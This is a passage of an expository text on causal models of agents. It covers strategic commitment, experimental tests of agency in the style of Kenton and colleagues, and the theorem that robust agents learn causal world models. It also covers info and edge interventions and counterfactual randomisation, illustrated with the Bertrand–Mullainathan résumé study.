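This example relies on two assumptions about Alice. The first is that she is willing to cooperate although she gains nothing by it. If Bob cooperates, she goes free either way, and if he defects, she is better off defecting. A slightly larger reward would remove the need for this assumption by making cooperation her only best response when Bob cooperates. The second assumption, which is harder to avoid, is that Alice expects Bob to play an equilibrium of the game *she* sees, as if he had also heard about the reward. If she knew he hadn't, she would expect him to defect and would defect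 too, and the total would be −4. The method represents what each agent knows about the game, but not what agents know about each other's knowledge.

### Committing in view of others

An agent can also gain by fixing its own decision rule where others can see. The gardener and the neighbour share a lawn, and each would rather the other watered it. If the gardener visibly gives away the sprinkler, the neighbour's best response is to water, and the gardener gets 10. If the gardener used to do the watering and gives the sprinkler away in secret, the lawn stays dry and both get 0.

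Mishra and colleagues treat such a commitment as an intervention on the agent's own decision rule that the other agents know about. In their example, a leader chooses between Top and Bottom, and a follower between Left and Right. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Top, which is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays Left, and the leader gets 2 while the follower gets 1. If the leader commits to Bottom and the follower knows it, the follower plays Right, and the leader gets 3 while the follower gets 2.

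The leader can do even better by committing to a random choice. If the leader plays Top with probability p, the follower expects p from Left and 2(1 − p) from Right, so it prefers Right when p is below two thirds. The leader then gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which is 3.5 when p is one half. When p is two thirds, the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets about 3.67 only if the follower still chooses Right, so a cautious leader would choose a slightly smaller p.

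If the leader commits to Bottom in secret, the follower keeps playing Left. Mishra and colleagues say the leader then gets 2, but the leader's payoff for Bottom against Left in their own table is 1, so the leader does worse by committing in secret than by not committing.

In the mechanised graph, a commitment cuts the arrow from the follower's rule to the leader's rule and keeps the reverse arrow. The leader must therefore be unable to back out. Once the follower has settled on Right, the leader would get 4 by switching to Top, so a follower who thinks the leader can still switch will play Left.

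A commitment is also an unusual intervention because the leader, who is a player in the game, chooses it based on the same payoffs that would normally determine the leader's rule. We can ignore this if we only want to know what happens after the leader commits. But to predict whether the leader will commit, we would have to add that choice to the game as an earlier decision.

### What the answers assume

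Hammond and colleagues assume that all the agents know the true game, including the share of hard workers and everyone's payoffs. They say this assumption could be relaxed, but that would make the theory more complicated. The assumption matters in the hospital example. If we modelled the hospital as a game in which everyone knows the recovery rates, no mild patient would have a reason to exaggerate. We would then predict a recovery rate of 0.60 instead of the correct 0.575, even though we had allowed the patients to respond to the rule.

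We also have to know how agents choose their rules. If a degree is compulsory and the firm knows it, the firm's expected utility is 0.5 from hiring everyone and −0.5 from rejecting everyone. A firm that always plays a best response hires everyone, which is why we got a single answer of 3.5 for the worker. But a firm that accepts any rule with expected utility within 1 of the best might hire with any probability, so the worker's expected utility could be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. That is the same range as for a secret forced degree, so knowing that the firm is aware of the intervention no longer narrows the answer.

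Real agents may also take time to respond. Lucas expected people to adjust slowly to unexplained changes in policy. Until they finish adjusting, their behavior does not fully fit either the old policy or the new one. The calculation for a secret intervention is then a good guide only while the other agents are unaware of the change.

Even if everyone knows the game and plays best responses, the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach. Mishra and colleagues imagine moving the job market to a town where everyone is hard-working, and everyone knows it. The firm now hires every worker in every equilibrium, but the workers may all still get degrees if the firm would be suspicious enough of an applicant without one. The workers' expected utility is 5 if nobody gets a degree and 4 if everybody does. Before the move it was 5, 4 or 3.5, so the change could leave them up to 1.5 better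 off or up to 1 worse off.

One way to get a single number is to assign probabilities to the equilibria. In the insurance example, Hammond and colleagues treat all the equilibria as equally likely and find that the ban reduces the share of customers who switch by 14.4 percentage points. Mishra and colleagues have their algorithm pick an equilibrium at random. Neither paper gives a reason to think that real agents are equally likely to end up in each one.

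Another way is to rule out implausible equilibria. Game theorists often require a policy to remain a best response when other agents occasionally make mistakes, a condition called trembling-hand perfection. This condition would rule out Alice's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because by cooperating she gains nothing if Bob cooperates and loses 3 if he defects by mistake.

The same condition rules out much less in the job market. In the no-degrees equilibrium, the firm's treatment of applicants with degrees would depend on who goes to university by mistake. If hard and lazy workers are equally likely to do so, the firm should hire applicants with degrees. If lazy workers are more than twice as likely to, it should reject those applicants. The condition allows either pattern, so q can still be 0 or 1, and the worker with a secret forced degree can still end up with −1.5 or 3.5. To narrow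 this down, we would need to know how the firm has treated the few applicants with degrees it has met, or what it believes about them.

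## Experiments that show whether a system is an agent

In the job market example, we assumed that the worker and the firm were agents. It is less obvious whether a thermostat or a trained computer program is one. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental test. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm meets this definition if it would change its price after learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

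A do-intervention on an ordinary variable can't test whether a system is an agent, because it leaves every decision rule unchanged. The experimenter has to make a pre-policy intervention, which means changing a mechanism and letting the system learn of the change before its policy is set.

### The mouse and the cheese

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. The causal graph has arrows from the mouse's choice to its position and from its position to its utility.

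A mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and one that goes left gets it with probability 0.30. Suppose the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 for one trial, without warning. The mouse still goes right, and its chance of success falls to 0.30. If the experimenter makes the change permanent and the mouse learns this, it goes left and its chance of success returns to 0.70.

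A clockwork mouse that always turns right would succeed 30% of the time in both cases. The single trial therefore can't tell the two mice apart, but the permanent change can. The experimenter can also change the ice:

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if the mouse goes right | Success if the mouse goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
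| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Changing both mechanisms at once makes the mouse go right again. An experimenter who tried only this combination might conclude that the mouse ignores its surroundings, so it is important to vary one mechanism at a time.

The experimenter can't tell the mouse about the ice, so the mouse has to learn from repeated trials. A change to a mechanism stays in place for all the trials. The experimenter waits until the mouse's behaviour has settled, then records many choices to estimate its decision rule. A change to an ordinary variable is made after the behaviour has settled and affects only one trial, so the mouse has no chance to adapt to it.

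### From experiments to a game graph

The aim is to recover the game graph, which labels each variable as a decision, a utility or a chance variable and shows which agent each decision and utility belongs to. Kenton and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. **Find the arrows.** Take any two variables, including mechanism variables. Hold all the others fixed, vary the first and see whether the second changes. If it does, draw an arrow.
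2. **Find the arrows that reveal goals.** An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is "terminal" if it passes two tests. V's mechanism must still respond when W no longer affects anything downstream, and it must stop responding when V no longer affects anything downstream.
3. **Label the variables.** If a variable's mechanism has a terminal arrow coming in, the variable is a decision. If its mechanism has one going out, it is a utility. All the rest are chance variables.
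4. **Group them into agents.** Decisions and utilities that are connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, the first step finds arrows to its decision rule from the mechanism for its position (the ice) and from the mechanism for its utility (where the cheese tends to be). The second step distinguishes between these two arrows. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice. The arrow from the ice therefore fails the first test, and the mouse's position is only a means of getting cheese.

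The arrow from the cheese passes the first test because nothing is downstream of the mouse's utility. It also passes the second, because if the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square regardless of what it chooses, the mouse has no reason to respond to the cheese's location. The procedure correctly labels the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as a utility.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct game graph under five assumptions:

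- Each agent's decisions and utilities are linked by causal paths, and different agents' decisions and utilities form separate groups.
- Every agent plays a best response in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
- An agent with several equally good rules always breaks the tie in the same way.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows coming in.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents through any deterministic function.

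The second assumption is strong. A mouse that is content with a 30% chance of cheese might keep going to the right even after the cheese has moved, and the experiment would fail to identify it as an agent. Kenton and colleagues note that the procedure can find a decision under weaker conditions, as long as some available change would alter the agent's policy, but it may also label some variables as decisions when they are not.

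The first assumption rules out some common situations. If a robot assists a person and has the same utility, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. The procedure also misses an agent whose choice affects only someone else's utility, even if that agent could gain by committing to a rule that the other would respond to.

The number of agents can also depend on how much detail the model includes. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward from each possible action, and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The procedure finds two agents, a critic that aims for accurate predictions and an actor that aims for high ones. If the modeller leaves out the critic, the model has one agent, which aims for reward. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proves that this simpler model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one.

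### Thermostats, trained programs and rocks

Suppose someone rewires a thermostat so that it controls a cooler instead of a heater. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that the thermostat will turn up the cooler whenever the temperature drops, making the room even colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

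The same applies to most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Once the policy is frozen after training, it will not change if its actions start to have different effects. Retraining the program in the new environment would produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent and the frozen policy generally does not.

A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size, so it isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes the rock, which they see as an advantage over an earlier definition, on which a system is an agent if we can describe its behaviour briefly by naming a goal. That earlier definition depends only on what the system in fact does, and the rock does just what it would do if its goal were to block the pipe.

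But if a plumber chose the rock to fit the pipe, the plumber and the rock together would pass the test. The result depends on whether we include the plumber, but the test is still useful for prediction because it separates the changes a system will adapt to from those it won't. If someone swaps the heater for a cooler tonight, the thermostat will fail, but if the manufacturer hears that customers are buying coolers, next year's thermostats will probably work with them.

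A frozen policy can also pass the test if it takes news about the world as an input. For example, a delivery robot that reads notices about closed roads can change its route without further training. Whether its policy has changed depends on how we describe the notice. If we treat it as an ordinary observation, the robot has followed the same rule all along, but if we treat it as news about a mechanism, the robot has switched rules.

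*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that, for some systems, one plausible choice of variables leads us to find an agent and another does not. Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on which variables the model includes. For example, if we left the cheese out of the mouse's graph, the procedure would label the mouse's position as its utility.

One could also object that mechanism variables exist only in the modeller's description. There is ice on the floor, but no separate object called the probability of slipping. If nobody can change a mechanism, and we know about it only from the values of the variable it governs, the mechanism variable is just our estimate. Any arrow between the two variables should then arguably run from the governed variable to the estimate.

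Kenton and colleagues require a definite procedure for measuring and setting every mechanism. This answers the objection in the mouse's case, because the experimenter can roughen the ice or change how often the cheese goes on each side. It works less well for another of their examples, a system that recommends articles to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If engineers fitted that model to past clicks, a change in how articles affect people's opinions would change the predictions, and therefore the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system influences opinions in a goal-directed way. This seems right as a thought experiment, but nobody can simply set how people's opinions respond to articles.

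People can also abandon a policy after a single event, so an ordinary variable can affect a decision rule. The modeller can deal with this by adding the event as an observation and extending the rule to cover it, but only if they think of the event beforehand.

### Agents that adapt well must have a causal model

A system can pass Kenton and colleagues' test by adapting to one change. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent adapts well to a great many changes, we could work out a causal model of its environment from its choices alone. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

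The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The agent knows which change is in force and has a policy for each one.
- The possible changes include setting any variable in the environment to a value, altering its values by a fixed rule (such as swapping "yes" and "no"), hiding observations from the agent, and choosing between such changes by lottery.
- We know the agent's utility function.
- The agent's decision affects its utility directly, and not by changing the environment.
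- No single policy is best in every environment. This means that the agent can't observe everything relevant.

The gardener who decides whether to run the sprinkler meets these conditions, because the sprinkler doesn't affect the weather and the gardener doesn't know whether it will rain. Suppose we know that a wet lawn is worth 10 and running the sprinkler costs 5, but we know nothing about the weather. The gardener knows the chance of rain and always makes the best choice, which is to run the sprinkler if that chance is below one half. We can announce any change, but we never tell the gardener the season.

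1. **Rain in the wet season.** We announce a lottery. With probability q we make the season wet, and otherwise we prevent rain. The gardener leaves the sprinkler off when q is close to 1 and starts to water once q falls below 5/6. At that point the chance of rain must be one half, so the probability of rain in the wet season is 0.5 ÷ 5/6 = 0.6.
2. **Rain in the dry season.** With probability q we make the season dry, and otherwise we make it rain. The gardener switches at q = 5/9, so the probability of *no* rain in the dry season is 0.5 ÷ 5/9 = 0.9.
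3. **The arrow.** The two probabilities of rain, 0.6 and 0.1, are different, so the season affects rain. Since the graph has no loops, rain doesn't affect the season.
4. **The seasons.** With probability q we change nothing, and otherwise we make it rain. The gardener switches at q = 10/13, so the overall probability of no rain is 0.65. A 0.35 chance of rain is halfway between 0.1 and 0.6, so the two seasons are equally likely.

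We have now recovered the whole weather model by watching a sprinkler. The general proof works similarly, starting with the variables that directly affect the agent's utility, then moving on to their causes, and so on. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments because in rare cases a variable's effects on expected utility cancel out exactly, so they can't be detected from the agent's choices.

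Richens and Everitt also cover imperfect agents. An agent's regret is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of its own policy. If the gardener's regret can be as high as 0.5, the switch in the first step could come anywhere between q = 0.75 and q = 0.92, so our estimate of the chance of rain in the wet season could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.67. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regrets the worst possible error grows in proportion to the regret, and that weak causal links may become impossible to detect. They also prove a converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with low regret.

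Richens and Everitt say that an agent has "learned" a causal model if its policies contain enough information to reconstruct one. As Levine notes, this doesn't settle how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. A large enough table listing the best action for every announcement would also qualify. The theorem also applies only to extremely capable agents, since they have to do well under every change on the list. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that can adapt to fewer changes would reveal only part of the model.

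### Later work

The assumption that decisions don't change the environment excludes most robots and the mouse, whose choice affects its position. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version of the theorem without this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives a small example in which an agent switches decisions at q = 5/7, which implies a probability of 0.5 ÷ 5/7 = 0.7. They say the agent's utility is 1 if its decision and a hidden variable are both 1, but an agent with that utility would never have a reason to switch. Their figures are correct if the utility is 1 whenever the two match.

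Ceriscioli and Mohan also show that one highly adaptable agent can reveal enough about an environment for us to calculate the best policies for other agents in it. They fix the other agents' policies while they study the first agent. This avoids the problem of the job market, where each agent's rule depends on the other's, but the other agents then don't respond to the announcements.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) considers agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment, instead of one goal in many environments. How likely each action is to lead from one state to another can be inferred from their policies. But these probabilities don't always show whether one part of a state affects another, so adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent that only looks one step ahead may need no world model.

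*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent has low regret on average, so the agent can do badly on some goals. In the proof, the agent bets on how often an action will succeed. Before making 100 attempts, it bets either on "at most k successes" or on "more than k". If the action works 70% of the time, a good agent will switch from the second bet to the first as k rises past around 70. Nayebi also proves that such bets generally can't be used to answer questions on Pearl's third level, such as what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently.

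In all these results except part of Nayebi's, the agent has a great deal of information about its situation. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that the agent is told which change is in force. The agent has to infer this from experience, so whatever it knows about the change must be in its memory.

Researchers have also begun to study how language models use causal knowledge. *ACED-Bench* (2026) gives them a scientific scenario with a hidden causal model and lets them choose interventions. A program generates the causal model separately from the scenario, so the scenario does not determine the answer. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents that plan with a causal model against agents that predict from past sequences of events. These experiments are closer to testing the theorem's converse, that a causal model helps an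 agent adapt, than to testing the theorem itself.

To apply the theorem to a language model, researchers could use the prompt to describe each change and look for the points at which the model's choice switches. They would need to know the model's utility function, and the model would have to do well under all the changes. Language models often give different answers to the same question, whereas Richens and Everitt's procedure requires knowing the agent's exact policy for each change. Levine lists as an open problem how many answers researchers would need if each were only a random sample from the policy.

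## Changing the message an agent receives

An information-channel intervention changes what an agent receives about a variable without changing the variable. In the job market, somebody who wants the firm to think that a worker has a degree can either force the worker to get one or intervene on the information channel by forging a certificate. In the equilibrium where half of the hard workers go to university, secretly forcing every worker to get a degree leads the firm to hire them all and gives them an expected utility of 3.5. Secretly forging certificates for all of them also gets them all hired, but only the quarter of workers who chose university lose utility by attending, so the workers' expected utility is 5 − 0.25 = 4.75.

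### Keeping the value and changing its effects

Gong and Zhu (2019), in *Info Intervention*, propose an operator for this kind of change. The info intervention on X leaves X's mechanism and value alone, and computes X's effects as if X were x. Gong and Zhu write it σ(X = x), but info(x) avoids confusion with the symbol for soft interventions. In the hospital example, severity Z affects both treatment T and recovery Y, and the ε terms stand for background variables:

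| | No intervention | do(t) | info(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Z = f_Z(ε_Z) | Z = f_Z(ε_Z) | Z = f_Z(ε_Z) |
| Treatment | T = f_T(Z, ε_T) | T = t | T = f_T(Z, ε_T) |
| Recovery | Y = f_Y(T, Z) | Y = f_Y(T, Z) | Y = f_Y(t, Z) |

The do-operator removes the arrows into treatment, and the info intervention removes the arrows out of it. The factorisation keeps all its factors, but wherever X appears as a parent, x takes its place:

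P(v₁, …, vₙ; info(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ, with X replaced by x)

Since treatment keeps its mechanism, we can still ask what the doctors would have chosen. Under info(treated), patients whom the doctors would treat recover at a rate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52, and patients whom they would leave untreated recover at a rate of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58. Treating the second group would lower their recovery rate, which is 0.62 without treatment. We can't make this comparison within the model for do(treated), because every patient there has the same value of T.

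The comparison already belongs to Pearl's third level, and the same kind of calculation showed that the gamblers should switch machines. Gong and Zhu's graph makes it easier to see by showing the doctors' choice and the recovery that would follow treatment side by side. The graph shows that these two are independent once severity is known, which lets the hospital estimate the effect of treatment from its records.

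For all variables other than X, the two operators give the same probabilities. The doctors treat half of the patients, so the recovery rate under do(treated) is the average of 0.52 and 0.58, which is 0.55. Gong and Zhu show that the formula that adjusts for severity and the three rules of the do-calculus carry over unchanged.

They also claim an advantage for variables such as age, which nobody can set. They interpret info(age = 32) as the question of what a person's income would be if the company were told that the person was 32. This question makes sense, but the equations answer it only if age affects the other variables in the model solely through what the company is told. If age also affects cholesterol, info(age = 32) computes the person's cholesterol as if their body were 32, even though telling the company an age cannot change anyone's cholesterol. Anyone who finds do(age = 32) meaningless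 has the same reason to object to that part of the calculation.

### Splitting a variable in two

Thomas Richardson and James Robins had introduced a similar device in 2013, the single-world intervention graph, which splits the variable into two nodes. In the hospital's graph, one treatment node keeps the arrow from severity and represents the doctors' choice. The other is fixed at "treated" and keeps the arrow to recovery. No arrow connects the two. The graph is called "single-world" because all its variables belong to one hypothetical situation, so it never combines what would happen with treatment and what would happen without it.

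Gong and Zhu's graph does the same job without the fixed node. They list three further advantages over the split graph. The first is that the link between the hypothetical probabilities and the observed ones follows from a definition, while Richardson and Robins have to assume it. This seems only to move the assumption into the definition, since a graph meets Gong and Zhu's definition only if the link holds. The second is that their approach offers a systematic set of tools like Pearl's, which they say the split graph lacks. The third is that it extends to single arrows, which they think would be hard with split nodes. But *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) had already described a way to do this with split nodes, using one node for the variable's natural value and one for each different value to send.

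The larger casino graph, which gives the gambler's intention its own node, also splits a variable in two, but it connects the two nodes with an arrow, so the value passed on can depend on the natural value. Skalnes proves that intervening in this way on the original graph gives the same probabilities as a soft intervention on the added node.

### Deceiving the bank

The basic info intervention sends the false value to every effect of X. We have to intervene on a single arrow to deceive one agent without changing anything else.

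Suppose 40% of loan applicants have a high income and the rest a low one. People with a high income would repay a loan with probability 0.9 and people with a low income with probability 0.5. The bank approves everyone whose reported income is high and nobody else. Income therefore has one arrow to approval and another to repayment. The bank gains 10 from a loan that the borrower repays and loses 30 from one that the borrower doesn't, so it needs a repayment probability above 0.75 to make a profit. (All the figures are invented.)

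| Intervention | Share with high income | Share approved | Share who would repay | Bank's profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.66 | 2.4 |
| do(income = high) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| info(income = high) | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| "High" sent to approval only | 0.4 | 1 | 0.66 | −3.6 |
| "High" sent to repayment only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Raising everybody's income makes the bank approve everyone, and 90% repay. Forging the reports also makes the bank approve everyone, but only 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66% repay, and the bank makes a loss. The basic info intervention gives the wrong answer for forgery because it makes poor applicants repay as if they were rich. In the last row, a relative might help each poor applicant repay without the bank knowing, so the bank still rejects them.

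Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen call an intervention on arrows an edge intervention. It assigns a value to each chosen arrow, and arrows from the same variable can be assigned different values. Each variable then gets its value from its usual mechanism, using the assigned values for the chosen arrows and the actual values for the rest. If all the arrows out of X are assigned the same value, the effects of X behave as they would under a do-intervention on X.

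Edge interventions can also divide an effect into parts. An applicant's income affects the bank's profit directly, through repayment, and indirectly, through approval. The bank makes 6 on average from a high-income applicant and nothing from a low-income one, whom it rejects. If a low-income applicant forges the report, the bank can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10. The total effect of high income on profit is therefore 6, which splits as follows:

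- **Indirect effect:** changing low to high on the arrow to approval moves the profit from 0 to −10, an effect of −10.
- **Direct effect:** then changing low to high on the arrow to repayment moves it from −10 to 6, an effect of +16.

The same division helps researchers find out how much a drug affects survival through a dangerous side effect. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen recommend this division only if one can at least imagine changing the part of the treatment that produces a particular effect. For example, if smoking harms the heart only through nicotine, nicotine-free cigarettes would have the same effect on the heart as not smoking.

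Gong and Zhu's generalised info intervention allows the same changes and others. It puts a function on each chosen arrow, so the message can depend on the true value. For example, the public might hear that a price is a dollar higher than it is, or 10% higher. If the bank requires an income of £30,000 and every applicant overstates theirs by 10%, the bank will approve anyone who earns more than about £27,300. In this version the arrow stays in the graph, because the report still carries information about income. To check which variables are independent, Gong and Zhu insert an extra node into each arrow.

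### What the calculation takes for granted

Using ordinary data to predict the effect of a forged report requires a stronger assumption than using it to predict the effect of a change in income. Suppose half of all applicants have savings, and the bank approves high-income applicants only if they have savings. Savings don't affect whether high-income applicants repay, but among low-income applicants, everyone with savings would repay and no one without savings would. The analyst's graph leaves savings out.

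An experiment that raised everyone's income would show no link between approval and repayment, because 90% of applicants would repay whether or not the bank approved them. Lowering everyone's income would show no link either, because the bank would reject everyone. The analyst would therefore conclude that if low-income applicants forged their reports, the bank would approve half of them and half of those would repay. In fact, all the approved applicants would repay, because the bank would approve only those with savings.

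The analyst's separate figures for approval and repayment are correct, but the analyst wrongly assumes that how an applicant would fare with a high reported income is unrelated to how the same applicant would behave with a low actual one. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that when arrows from one variable carry conflicting values that matter to the outcome, assumptions about one hypothetical situation at a time are never enough without others that connect different situations. Pearl's structural models with independent background variables include these connecting assumptions, but the usual randomised trials generally can't test them.

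In this case an experimenter could find out by sending the bank forged reports. We need the stronger assumption only when nobody can alter the message separately.

### How much an arrow matters

Instead of sending a chosen message, one can replace the message with noise. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, use this idea to measure the strength of an arrow. They think of the arrow from X to Y as a wire. Somebody cuts it and feeds the loose end with random values of X, drawn with their usual frequencies but independently of everything else. If Z stands for Y's other parents, Y's new mechanism is:

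P_cut(y | z) = Σₓ P(y | x, z) × P(x)

The strength of the arrow is the relative entropy between the original joint distribution and the new one, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

Strength = Σ P(v) × log₂ [P(v) / P_cut(v)], summed over all states v

Suppose somebody shuffles the income reports before they reach the bank. The bank still approves 40% of applicants, but they are now chosen at random, so the share of them who repay falls from 90% to 66%. The bank's profit per applicant falls from 2.4 to −1.44. The arrow from income to approval has a strength of 0.97 bits, while the arrow from income to repayment has only 0.14 bits, because knowing income leaves repayment much less certain than approval.

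In Janzing and colleagues' example, old people are more likely to ask for a vaccine and less likely to benefit from it. Cutting the arrow from wanting the vaccine to becoming infected means giving the same number of doses to people chosen at random. This differs from do(vaccinated) and do(unvaccinated), which each set the variable to one value for the whole population.

If somebody cuts several arrows, the value each one carried is replaced with its own independent random draw. Suppose the bank receives each applicant's income from both a payslip and a tax return, which always agree, and raises an alarm if they differ. Replacing both with the *same* random value would still trigger no alarms, and the measure would make it look as if neither document mattered to the alarm. With independent draws, the documents disagree with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

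This measure depends on how much X varies as well as on how the receiver uses it. If 99% of applicants had a high income, the arrow to approval would have a strength of only 0.08 bits, even though the bank would be following the same rule. Janzing and colleagues chose this deliberately because they wanted to measure the influence X actually has, not the influence it could have. Sending an agent an unusual message is a better way to find out how it would respond to one.

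### Sending different messages in practice

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) shows when an experimenter can do this. The basic step, called counterfactual randomisation, is to randomise the value of X that reaches some of its effects while X itself keeps its natural value. One way to do this is to record what somebody was about to do and then have them do something else, as in the casino. The other way requires a variable that carries the information about X to the receiver and that the experimenter can alter.

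Their example of the second way is a computer program that issues speeding tickets from camera footage. A government wants to know whether the program penalises cars for being red. Giving drivers red or blue cars at random wouldn't settle this, because other people may react to a red car in ways that change its speed. The program detects a car's colour only from the pixels, so the government can film blue cars and recolour some of them red. If blue cars get tickets 4% of the time, red cars 6%, and blue cars recoloured red 5%, then one percentage point of the difference between red and blue cars comes from how the program treats colour, and the other from how people drive.

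An experimenter can send two receivers different messages about the same person. In another of their examples, a college uses one program to decide admissions and a second to decide scholarships. The college wants to know whether applicants who are admitted but refused a scholarship would still be refused one if they were of another race. If race shows only through the applicant's name, the college can send the same CV to the two programs under different names.

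Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated 1,000 cases in which the college trained its two programs to be fair by measures in which both programs always received the same name. In nearly half of these cases, the programs still discriminated by more than 5 percentage points on the question the college cared about. When the college used results from sending the programs different names, they nearly always met the requirement.

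The main limit on such experiments is that a person can go through each mechanism only once. If a recruiter has read an application under one name, nobody can find out what the same recruiter would have done on that occasion under another. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that even an experimenter who can alter every arrow separately can't observe a combination of outcomes that requires the same variable to respond to two different conditions. For instance, the college could not send two names if a single clerk read each application and wrote one summary for both programs.

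This limit makes sense for recruiters and patients, but it seems too strict for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, because the college can run the program twice, once with each input. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen likewise mention logic gates as a possible exception to the rule that nobody can observe responses to conflicting inputs.

The two ways of randomising can also help people to make better decisions. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine a woman who wants to limit her time on a social media platform, which exploits her habits. Each evening she uses it on her phone or her computer, and the platform shows her different advertisements on each. The table shows how often she stays within her limit:

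| How she chooses a device | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Follows her inclination | 65% |
| Ignores her inclination | 70% |
| Takes her inclination into account | 75% |
| Also logs in briefly on a random device to see which advertisements she gets | 80% |

In the last strategy, the choice of device takes three values on one evening: the device the user felt like using, the device that determines the advertisements, and the device she ends up using. It has been proved that no feasible strategy does better in problems with this structure. The result holds only if the brief login has no other effect on her, which is doubtful for a platform designed to keep people online.

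*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* extends its method for ruling out actions in advance to actions of this kind. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) ask what else one can calculate from the results of such experiments, since earlier methods accepted only data from Pearl's first two levels.

### What a name on a résumé changes

The college example comes from a real experiment. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave each résumé a name common among either white Americans, such as Emily or Greg, or Black Americans, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names.

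Race can affect a person's chances in many ways, including through the schools they went to or the jobs they have had. Assigning the names at random excludes these indirect effects, because the résumés are otherwise the same on average. The experiment therefore acts only on the arrow from an applicant's race to the employer's decision. It can show that employers treat similar applicants differently, but not how much race affects a real person's chances overall.

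We need two assumptions about names to read the gap of 3.2 percentage points as the effect of perceived race. One is that the name determines which race the employer believes the applicant to be. Raghavan and Bareinboim make this assumption for the college and say it is easier to defend when applications are highly standardised. On an ordinary résumé, a club or a home address might also suggest the applicant's race, so an employer could doubt what the name implies.

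The other assumption is that employers infer nothing else important from the name. Critics of the experiment have mostly attacked this assumption, arguing that names also suggest social class. Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt found in Californian birth records that Black women with distinctively Black names tended to come from poorer families. If employers cared only about class and used names to guess it, the experiment could have produced the same two callback rates.

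To test whether social class explained the gap, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared the names they used by how educated the mothers of children with those names tended to be. They found little evidence that it did. This check is reasonable, but it uses few names and assumes that employers' impressions follow the birth records. The sociologist Michael Gaddis later found that people are less likely to recognise a name as Black if it is more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. So an experimenter who picks names that suggest a higher social class may also weaken the message about race.

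The experiment is therefore strong evidence about the effect of names, and somewhat weaker evidence about the effect of race. An applicant called Lakisha gets a third fewer callbacks than one called Emily, whatever the employer infers from the name. An experimenter could separate race from class by stating both on the résumé, but few real applicants do this, and an employer might realise it was a test.

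## Changing what an agent can observe

An employer who doesn't want names to influence hiring can have somebody delete them before a recruiter reads the applications. This information-channel intervention closes the channel instead of sending a false message through it. In a causal graph, closing a channel removes an arrow into a decision, and opening one adds an arrow.

Changing whether a recruiter can see applicants' names changes the set of decision rules the recruiter can choose from, and is not a do-intervention on an ordinary variable. The applicants keep their names, and every mechanism except the recruiter's stays the same. Similarly, a gardener who can see the season has four deterministic rules for the sprinkler, while one who can't has only two, "always on" and "always off".

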